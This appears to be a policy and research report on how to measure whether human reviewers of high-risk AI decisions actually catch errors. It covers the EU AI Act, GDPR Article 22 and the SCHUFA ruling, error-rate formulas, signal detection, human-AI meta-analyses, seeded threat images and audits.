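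Member states might be able to ask for more than Article 27 requires. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the article sets only a minimum for public-sector deployers, and that member states may demand more rigorous scrutiny before deployment. The Act fully harmonises the duties on providers, so national authorities have much less room to add to them. On this view, a government could require its welfare agency to test its caseworkers before launching a system, but could not impose the same test on every company that sells welfare software.

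### Abilities or results

One can read Article 14 as a duty to give reviewers the ability and opportunity to oversee the system. The system must be designed so that people "can" oversee it effectively, and the reviewer must be "enabled" to understand the system, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Limiting the provider's duty in this way makes sense because the provider doesn't hire the loan officers, set their targets or decide how many applications they review in a day. Article 26 also protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own staff. On this reading, a provider that supplied a clear screen, honest instructions and a working override would have met its duty, even if a bank gave its loan officers 20 seconds per application.

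Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, takes this view in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. He concludes that Article 14 sets a standard of capability, but regulators can only observe procedure, such as whether the deployer assigned somebody and trained them, which is a poor proxy for capability. He also notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who cannot in fact overturn its output.

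The other reading is that oversight must actually reduce risk. Under Article 14, oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise" risks to people's health, safety and rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. The article also requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risk. The word "effective" suggests this reading too, because oversight that doesn't reduce risk fails to achieve its purpose.

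Article 9 gives this reading more support than Article 14 does. It requires testing to ensure that the system complies with every requirement in the same section of the Act, including Article 14. The provider must also judge the remaining risk acceptable. Suppose the credit-scoring company finds that its software would wrongly give low scores to 400 of every 10,000 creditworthy applicants, and it considers 100 acceptable. If review by loan officers is the only safeguard left, they must correct at least 300 of the 400 errors, or 75%. The company's file then depends on that catch rate, even if nobody has written it down, and a market surveillance authority could reasonably ask where it came from.

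A provider's lawyer would answer that "aim to" describes a purpose and does not guarantee a result. The lawyer could add that the Act defines performance as the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose, which leaves out the reviewer, and that Article 9 requires thresholds that suit the system and doesn't mention the people around it. These are good points, and the wording of Article 14 fits the first reading better. A provider that doesn't rely on reviewers to reduce its remaining risk could probably show only what that reading requires. But a provider that does rely on them has made a factual claim about what reviewers will catch, and it is hard to see how a training record could support that claim.

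The readings also differ less in practice than they appear to. Whether loan officers have been "enabled" to interpret a score correctly depends on what they can do. The company can find that out better with a short test than with any amount of documentation about the screen.

Under either reading, the Act does not require anyone to run a trial comparing outcomes with and without human review, or even to compare the reviewer and system together against the system alone. It sets no minimum catch rate, maximum false override rate or minimum time per case. It also does not require anyone to check reviewers' attention by planting cases with known answers, or to publish how well reviewers perform. Apart from the rule for biometric matches, Article 14 does not require a human in the loop, so a provider may choose a design in which people monitor the system and step in only when something looks wrong.

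AESIA recommends human-in-the-loop arrangements for most high-risk uses, because harm to someone's rights can be hard to undo. This is sensible for benefits and medicines, but the recommendation is about when a person acts, and a person who acts before a decision takes effect can still be wrong.

### Checklists, tests and standards

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of checking compliance. An auditor might use a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has been told about automation bias and has had training, and that there is a stop button. Researchers could instead have reviewers work with the system for a set time and measure whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately.

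The checklist is cheap, and an auditor using it would notice some serious failures, such as a reviewer who had no power to override decisions or a company that had trained nobody. It also gives a small company a clear idea of what to do. But a company can satisfy every item and still have reviewers who catch no errors. The items in the example also nearly restate Article 14, and the list could grow indefinitely, with items on reviewers' skills, the length of their shifts and much else.

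Testing answers the more important question but takes money and expertise. Someone has to design the study, find people to take part and interpret the results. Langer and colleagues point out that the findings may not carry over to another workplace, and it's unclear whether the company should test again after every software update or change of staff. Some risks have no agreed right answer to score reviewers against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once.

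Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with a test, perhaps testing only where the checklist leaves doubt. But a checklist is least likely to raise doubt when everything is in order on paper, and those are the cases that most need a test. It would be better to base the decision to test on the stakes. A bank that refuses thousands of loans a year based on a score should test its loan officers even if its paperwork is perfect, while an organisation that uses a low-stakes tool a few times a month could rely on the checklist.

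AESIA's forced-error tests need few resources, so a medium-sized deployer could run them. AESIA would allow them only in a test environment, so that a deliberate mistake doesn't reach a real person, but people who know they are being tested tend to pay more attention than usual. AESIA also gives no pass mark. Its list of documents that companies should produce includes manuals describing the forced-error function, but not the reviewers' results. A company could therefore discover that its reviewers miss most of the errors and follow the list exactly without recording this in that part of its file.

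Official standards were supposed to settle some of this. If a provider follows a European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider complies with the requirements the standard covers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing such standards for the AI Act, but those most relevant to oversight were still drafts in 2026. That May, the two bodies sent out drafts on logging (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) and risk management (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026) for comment.

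DIN, Germany's standards body, later published the draft on human oversight as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It released the draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. Following a draft at this stage does not create a presumption of compliance. DIN says the document is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Even a very good final version may therefore offer less guidance on workload, targets and staffing, which the deployer decides and which caused much of the damage in Poland.

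The international document ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), reached the draft stage in November 2025. The German comment period ended in February 2026, and there has been no sign of a final version since. As its title suggests, it offers guidance, so it is unlikely to give auditors a threshold to apply. A provider that finds no suitable standard must describe in its technical file how it met the requirements.

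Bauer suggests a different kind of proof. A firm that sells AI output with human backup could promise to pay if the backup fails, and only a firm with capable people could afford that promise. For the client to be fully compensated on average, the payment must be at least the loss divided by the chance of proving the failure. If a client would lose €10,000 and could prove one failure in four, the firm would have to promise €40,000. A court might see so large a sum as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. Measurement would also still be needed, because somebody has to show that the reviewer should have caught the mistake.

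### When a person counts as having decided

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is only a partial guide to the AI Act because it deals with a different question. Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, reports the researcher Cornelia Kutterer's suggestion that companies preparing for the AI Act take cues from the GDPR, since it already requires meaningful human involvement in some decisions. Evidence that a person influenced a decision is useful under both laws, but under the GDPR it can be enough even if the person made the decision worse.

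Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan usually has such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 applies to fixed rules as well as to machine learning, so it could still cover a European system like Robodebt that fell outside the AI Act.

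A company can stay outside Article 22 by having a person make the decision, but only if that person's involvement is real. Under the European guidance that warned against a "token gesture", the reviewer should also have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Under the same guidance, organisations should record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, when they assess the risks of using the data.

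In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave lenders scores for how likely people were to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

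The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The agency that calculated it would have no duty to explain.

The ruling gives a new use to agreement rates, such as the 95% for Spain's VioGén system. If a bank refuses 98% of people with low scores, that is fairly good evidence that it draws strongly on the score, which is what the court asked about. A credit agency that wants to show otherwise would need evidence from the lenders that use its scores, such as cases in which loan officers looked at income and savings and lent to people with low scores. Evidence that the scores were accurate would not help. Decisions can also become less automated and much worse, as they would if a loan officer overrode half the scores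 on a whim.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to state more directly when fully automated decisions are allowed. The change is part of a second omnibus law, separate from the one that amended the AI Act. The new text would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Companies could then automate some decisions with more confidence and would have less reason to add a token reviewer. The proposal does not specify how companies that keep their reviewers should prove that the reviewers are useful.

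### Rules outside the EU

Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant decisions automatically on wider grounds, provided that they tell people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", an idea that the EU has mostly left to guidance. In an example from the Information Commissioner, a manager who clicks to reject a candidate because of a low score would fail this test.

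California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed definition. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. A business avoids these rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act sets similar conditions, but as requirements for high-risk systems. In California, meeting the conditions frees the business from having to notify people and let them opt out, so it has a strong incentive to describe its reviewers generously.

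Langer and colleagues list Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries with similar but less specific rules. Two North American frameworks go further by requiring some testing. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal government departments and sorts systems into four levels of impact. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen candidates, and requires an independent auditor to calculate how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human discretion, so an employer can avoid the audit by arguing that its recruiters give the software's score little weight. The audit can reveal bias in the software, but it doesn't measure whether recruiters correct that bias.

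| Framework | Status | Effect of human review | Evidence expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Rules on automated decisions in force since February 2026 | Meaningful involvement takes a decision outside the rules | Records of the reviewer's authority and actual role; a working route to human intervention and challenge |
| California: automated decision rules | In force since January 2026; duties for existing uses start on 1 January 2027 | A reviewer who meets all three conditions takes a decision outside the rules | Proof of the reviewer's knowledge, analysis and authority; otherwise notices, opt-outs and a risk assessment |
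| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force since 2019 | A person must make the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Published impact assessment, testing before launch, monitoring of results |
| New York City: Local Law 144 | Enforcement since July 2023 | Software with little weight in the decision falls outside the law | Yearly independent bias audit with published selection rates |

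## Deciding what review is for and what to compare it with

A law can require a person to review automated decisions without specifying what the person should achieve. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that nobody can then assess whether the person improves the system or whether the law has worked. They list nine reasons a lawmaker might add a person, only some of which concern accuracy.

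Reviewers can also be unsure what their review is for. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers. Some looked for points the AI should not have awarded, some tried to make borderline marks fair, and many checked every answer and found it frustrating. Participants asked for a clearer idea of their role. Counting only the undeserved points each person removed would make those who worked on borderline marks appear to have done little.

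### Nine roles for a reviewer

The table lists the roles that Crootof and colleagues identify, with a measure that would suit each.

| Role | What the person is there to do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fix errors, adapt outputs to individual circumstances, counteract bias | Error rates with and without review, overall and by group |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Success and speed in simulated failures |
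| Justification | Give reasons for the decision | Whether the reasons are the real ones and help people contest it |
| Dignity | Treat the people affected as people | Whether they could put their case to someone able to change the decision |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Whether the person understood the system and could influence it |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has acted, or represent human values | Whether the person did what the deployer claims |
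| Friction | Slow decisions down | Length of the delay, and how many decisions change during it |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Jobs kept |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Whether users understand it and can finish their task |

Accuracy figures suit correction better than they suit the other roles of review, but the reference standard still needs care. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor whose patient refuses transfusions on religious grounds should override it. If the reference standard leaves out the refusal, the doctor's good decision will count as a false override.

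Counting how often reviewers correct bias also means choosing among competing definitions of fairness, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Suppose a bank's software refuses 30% of applicants from one district and 20% from another. Some of those refusals are errors the loan officer should catch if fairness means equal refusal rates, but they may all be correct if it means refusing only people who would not repay.

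Resilience needs a different kind of test because the reviewer has nothing to do in ordinary cases. A pilot may supervise an autopilot for years without an emergency, and the error rate on those flights doesn't show whether the pilot could take over in one. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of oversight "handover". The obvious way to measure it is to simulate failures.

When review is meant to serve justification or dignity, measuring what people can do is safer than asking them whether the process seemed legitimate. The things to measure are how many people reach someone with the power to change the decision, how long it takes, and how often a mistaken decision changes. Asking about legitimacy is less safe because, as Crootof and colleagues note, a person can make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the explanation is accurate. They also cite a 2021 study in which perceived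 legitimacy fell as AI played a larger part in a legal decision, although the way the data had been gathered mattered far more.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a separate test for accountability called "tracing", under which a system's behaviour must lead back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. Crootof and colleagues give an example that fails this test. In 2017 the US destroyer John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The captain had power over the destroyer's error-prone navigation system but did not understand it, and had put it into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

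One reviewer can fill several of these roles, and Crootof and colleagues observe that a regulator may want a person involved even if accuracy suffers. Evidence that review adds errors therefore doesn't always settle whether to keep it, but it does show how much accuracy is lost in exchange for the other benefits. A deployer might promise accuracy, find that its reviewers catch few errors, and then claim that their purpose was always to protect dignity. Writing down the purpose beforehand prevents this. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording the purpose of oversight, its specific goals and its measurable results. When they tried it on a hiring system, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

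### System alone, person alone, person with system

When review is meant to correct the system's errors, it matters how accurate the system is alone, how accurate a person is alone, and how accurate the person is when using the system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that measured all three on several tasks. Participants saw the AI's prediction and then gave their own answer.

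| Task | Person alone | System alone | Person with system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people scored 14 percentage points higher with the AI than without it, but the AI alone would have scored higher still, at 73%. Anyone who wants to know whether review helps has to compare the person and the system together with the system alone. Comparing them with the unaided person shows whether the system is a useful tool.

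This mistake is easy to make because people usually did the work unaided before they had the system. A hospital naturally asks whether its radiologists do better with the software than they did last year without it. That comparison can help the hospital decide whether to buy the software, but an improvement doesn't show that the radiologists are catching the software's errors.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system is worth using because review improves on the system alone. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial of about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In half of them, the judge received an algorithm's recommendation to release the person without payment or to require cash bail. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. The algorithm alone made significantly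 more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates or new violent crime, and it tended to recommend cash bail too often.

Judges using the algorithm did better than the algorithm alone, so the county could truthfully report that its judges had corrected the algorithm's mistakes. But the judges would have done just as well without the algorithm.

A system can also be so bad that improving on it means little. Michigan used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of the automatic accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. Even if review caused the whole difference, nearly half of the reviewed accusations were still wrong.

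The right comparison is with whatever the deployer would do without the system. Having a person do the work unaided is not always a realistic alternative. A platform with a million flagged posts a day cannot have people search everything by hand, so it might compare its software with user reports or a simpler filter.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose a system gets a share e of its cases wrong, and the reviewer has a catch rate h and a false override rate f. The reviewer leaves e(1 − h) of the cases wrong, and makes a further (1 − e)f wrong that the system had got right. The error rate after review is therefore:

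e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Subtracting this from e gives the improvement, he − f(1 − e). Review reduces errors only if he is greater than f(1 − e).

The formula is simplest when there are two answers, such as "remove" and "keep", because every override of a wrong output then corrects it. A moderator who has to choose among six rules may replace one wrong answer with another. The formula still works, but h must include only the overrides that reach the right answer.

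The table below applies it to 10,000 cases. The reviewer has a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 3% in both columns.

| | System wrong in 8% of cases | System wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 800 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 320 | 80 |
| Errors the reviewer introduces | 276 | 294 |
| Errors after review | 756 | 414 |

The same reviewer removes a net 44 errors from the worse system's decisions but adds a net 214 to the better system's. When the system is right 98% of the time, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a small false override rate produces many errors. The break-even error rate is e = f/(h + f), which here is 0.03/0.43, or about 7%. At an error rate of 2%, this reviewer would be useful only if they changed fewer than about one correct output in 120.

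This can mislead a deployer that counts only final errors. Suppose a software update reduces the system's error rate from 8% to 2%. Final errors fall from 756 to 414, and the manager may credit the review team, although the team's changes now more than double the system's errors.

However, counting errors equally is often wrong, because some do much more harm than others. A missed cancer, for example, is usually much worse than an unnecessary call-back. At an error rate of 2%, review corrects 80 errors and introduces 294. If each corrected error counts as much as ten introduced ones, the 80 corrections count as 800, and review is worthwhile again. In this example, review is worthwhile at any ratio above about 3.7 to 1.

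Whoever sets the ratio should base it on the harm to the people affected, and should do so before seeing the results, because a large enough ratio can make almost any review look worthwhile. The ratio also has to fit the kinds of error the reviewer corrects and introduces. Ten to one makes sense if the radiologist mostly finds cancers that the software missed and occasionally calls back a healthy woman. But a radiologist who wrongly dismisses an alert causes a cancer to be missed, and the same ratio would give that error the weight of a needless call-back. Calculating the result separately for cases the software flagged and cases it did not avoids this problem.

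Reviewers also cost money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for when to review the output of software that reads figures from documents. Let q be the probability that an output is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that the output is wrong after review. Accepting the output unchecked loses (1 − q)L on average, while reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is therefore cheaper only if q is below 1 − r − c/L.

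If a review costs €5 and leaves 2% of answers wrong, and an error would cost €200, review is worthwhile whenever the software is less than 95.5% likely to be right. If an error would cost €20, the threshold is 73%. Using a single threshold would waste reviewers' time on trivial figures or leave important ones unchecked. The rule depends on the software's confidence scores being accurate. It also treats the error rate after review as fixed, although a reviewer may leave more errors in hard cases than in easy ones.

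Sending reviewers only the uncertain cases raises the error rate among the cases they see, which makes review more likely to help, but it doesn't make reviewers better at catching errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks (2026)* tested people on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. Showing participants the AI's two most likely answers improved their accuracy on the questions the AI had got right, but did not meaningfully improve it on those the AI had got wrong.

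The catch rate may also fall as a system improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. If the reviewer in the table caught only 20% of errors once the system's error rate fell to 2%, 454 errors would remain instead of 414. A test in which half the outputs are wrong may therefore greatly overstate the catch rate for a system that is wrong in 2% of cases.

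### Ability and caution

A reviewer who overrides more readily will usually catch more errors but also change more correct outputs. Langer and colleagues analyse this with signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal, here an error by the system, from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, from response bias, how readily they report an error given the evidence.

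Imagine that every output gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but there is some overlap. The reviewer overrides everything above a cut-off. The standard model assumes that the impressions from wrong and correct outputs form two bell curves of equal width, and it measures sensitivity as the distance between their centres:

d′ = Z(h) − Z(f)

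Z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For a catch rate (h) of 40% and a false override rate (f) of 3%, d′ is −0.25 − (−1.88), or 1.63. The response bias is −½[Z(h) + Z(f)], about 1.07 here. A positive bias means the reviewer is reluctant to override.

Changing the cut-off while keeping the sensitivity at 1.63 gives the following results for 10,000 cases.

| False override rate | Catch rate | Errors left if system makes 800 | Errors left if system makes 200 |
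|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 1,208 | 1,052 |
| 3% | 40% | 756 | 414 |
| 1% | 24% | 700 | 250 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 753 | 196 |

With the worse system, this reviewer should override less often than they do now, even though their catch rate would fall to 24%. A deployer that set staff a target for catching errors could easily lead them to override more often instead. With the better system, no cut-off helps much. The most cautious reviewer in the table reduces errors by four in 10,000 cases, which hardly justifies employing them if all errors count equally. Review would be useful only if the reviewer got better at recognising errors, perhaps with more time or information.

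The distinction also affects what a deployer should fix. Poland's employment counsellors had to justify every change to a profile, which could have made them reluctant to override even the profiles they recognised as bad. In that case, training them to recognise more would not have helped. But they may also have recognised very few bad profiles. Without a reference standard for the profiles, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

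The model fits less well when reviewers approve cases without reading them. Someone who does this for half the cases will catch few errors, and calculating their sensitivity would make a problem of workload or motivation look like a lack of ability.

Measuring only overall accuracy can also miss a change in how much evidence people require. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had a tool for exploring the evidence but no recommendations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But compared with people who worked alone, those who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence, while those with the exploration tool did not differ significantly.

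The experiment used word puzzles and measured how readily people accepted a theme, not how readily they overrode the AI. Still, if police officers matching suspects shifted in a similar way, they would make more false accusations and miss fewer offenders, with no change in overall accuracy. Anyone reporting on reviewers should therefore include both kinds of error.

### What experiments have found

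The EDPS calls it misleading to assume that a person and a machine together are inherently better. The best-known evidence is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, yielding 370 comparisons. To combine results from different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation.

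People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The result depended heavily on which of the two was better. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

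The average combines studies of people ranging from doctors reading scans to paid online volunteers, and the results varied enormously. About 85% of the comparisons came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, and in those the combination did worse by 0.27. In tasks such as writing it did better by 0.19, though that could be due to chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. A regulator should not use −0.23 as an estimate for a particular welfare office or hospital.

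Critics also object to how the experiments treated their participants. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learned whether they had been right. Only ten included conditions with such feedback. When participants had AI explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the range of uncertainty included no gain.

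No study had randomly assigned feedback, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference. The criticism of experiments without feedback is strongest for jobs where people can soon learn whether they were right, as a radiologist can from a biopsy. Such experiments may be fairly realistic for a loan officer, who doesn't find out whether refused applicants would have repaid.

The 2024 figures mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since built an automated successor, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI by late October 2026, almost none of them in the earlier set. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

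Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the other 91% can show that AI helps people but not whether people improve on the AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, so errors by the agents may remain. An exploratory analysis found that people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. This suggests that having a person recheck a system's entire answer may be a poor use of their time.

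Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, looked more closely at what people do with AI advice, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When people initially disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Combined with how often each kind of disagreement arose, these figures imply a catch rate of about 45% and a false override rate of about 18%. The formula gives an error rate of about 27%, compared with the AI's 23%. These are rough averages for people receiving advice, not appointed reviewers. In some datasets, people with advice beat the AI.

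Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI decide independently, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree. They calculated the accuracy of this method from answers that people had already given without AI advice, and it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. It would need a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. When the AI was wrong, however, the method was about 12 percentage points less accurate than giving one person the advice, because the tie-breaker often made the same mistake as the AI. A deployer that employs reviewers mainly to stop rare but serious errors might reasonably prefer to keep giving one person the advice, despite the lower overall accuracy.

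## Choosing a study design and a sample size

A bank has to study its own staff to find out how many bad scores its loan officers catch, because it can't work that out from an average over a hundred experiments. The study may take a few days or several years. Shorter designs measure how well reviewers spot errors, and longer ones can also show how review affects the people subject to the decisions.

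### Seeded cases

The cheapest method is to plant cases with known answers (seeded cases) in a reviewer's ordinary work. Many airports do this with Threat Image Projection, software that adds pictures of bombs, guns and knives to X-ray images of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes how it works. The software projects a stored threat onto 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the screen immediately shows that the threat was fictional, and the screener checks the bag again without it. If the screener lets the bag through, the software records a miss.

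A deployer could test oversight in the same way by planting wrong outputs. For example, a bank's software could show a loan officer a low score for a past applicant who repaid the loan, then withdraw the case once the officer had answered. AESIA would keep deliberate errors out of live work, but the airports' experience suggests they can be safe there as long as the software removes each one before anybody acts on it.

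Judging one person takes a lot of planted cases. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They split each screener's results in half and checked whether the people who did well in one half also did well in the other. On a scale where 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfect consistency, about 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. That is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the result has consequences for the person. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability r₂ of a test k times as long as one with reliability r₁:

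r₂ = kr₁ / (1 + (k − 1)r₁)

By this formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 planted threats, and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to check more than 13,000 bags to encounter 390 planted threats.

The scores reflected real ability. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners who did better on planted threats were more likely to catch the real items. The method works only if the planted threats are hard enough, because when screeners catch more than about 90% of them, the differences between screeners are too small to measure well.

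Planted cases can also look artificial, and a reviewer who learns to recognise them will score well without getting any better at finding real errors. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats. The screeners judged that 34% of the images contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a threat item where no terrorist would hide it. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags.

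The score covers only the types of error that somebody thought to plant. A bank can plant cases in which its software undervalues self-employed people only if it already knows about that problem. The airport's system also recorded only hits and misses, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect score. A deployer also needs to check some correct outputs to measure the false override rate.

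Planting errors makes them more common, and people find a larger share of targets when targets are common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as large a share of targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and security officers show the same effect. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who rarely see a target report fewer real ones but also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests they become more cautious about reporting anything.

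Suppose a bank's software is wrong in 2% of cases, and the bank plants errors in another 3%. Loan officers will see an error in one case in 20 instead of one in 50, so they will probably catch a larger share of errors but also override more correct decisions. If the bank plants errors for only a month, the catch rate it measures will be too high to represent the rest of the year. Airports plant threats all the time, partly to keep screeners alert, so their scores reflect normal working conditions.

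### Laboratory studies

In a laboratory reader study, reviewers work through a fixed set of past cases with known answers, and the software's output is wrong in some of them. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and were significantly less accurate when the software's suggestion was wrong.

Everyone sees the same cases, so this design is good for comparing oversight arrangements. A hospital could test whether radiologists catch more errors with two minutes per case than with 20 seconds, and Langer and colleagues suggest comparing kinds of explanation this way. The design is much worse at predicting the catch rate in ordinary work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, whereas the standard laboratory search task has a target in half the trials. A representative set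 of 50 mammograms would usually contain no cancers, so researchers have to add some. Participants also know that researchers are watching them and that their mistakes won't harm a patient.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an online experiment to test whether reviewers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. The researchers then trained software to predict who would perform well. A "generic" version used the applicant's gender and nationality along with other details, and a "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

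In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. The experiment gave 474 of them the fair version of the software, 477 the generic version and 460 no software. Those with the generic version knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

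The researchers estimated how much being a woman, or being Italian, changed an applicant's chances when age, education, income and interview score were the same. This measure of discrimination doesn't require a right answer for each pair, but it commits the researchers to one definition of fairness.

Without software, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair version removed their preference for women but did not reduce their nationality bias. The generic version favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, and professionals who used it discriminated against women and Italians. Despite the warning, professionals were as likely to follow the generic version as the fair one. They didn't follow either version closely. When the software graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. They therefore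 lost most of the benefit of the software's accuracy but still adopted some of its bias.

This is good evidence that telling people about a system's bias is not enough to correct it. It is weaker evidence about how recruiters choose a colleague they will have to work with, because only a few euros were at stake. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's summary, recommends giving decision-makers such guidance and data on their own performance, and continuously monitoring outcomes.

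### Random audits

In an audit, the deployer takes a random sample of real decisions from the past month, and experts decide each case again without seeing the software's output or the reviewer's answer. If the logs include the software's original output, the deployer can compare them with the experts' answers to measure the software's error rate, the reviewer's catch rate and the false override rate in ordinary conditions.

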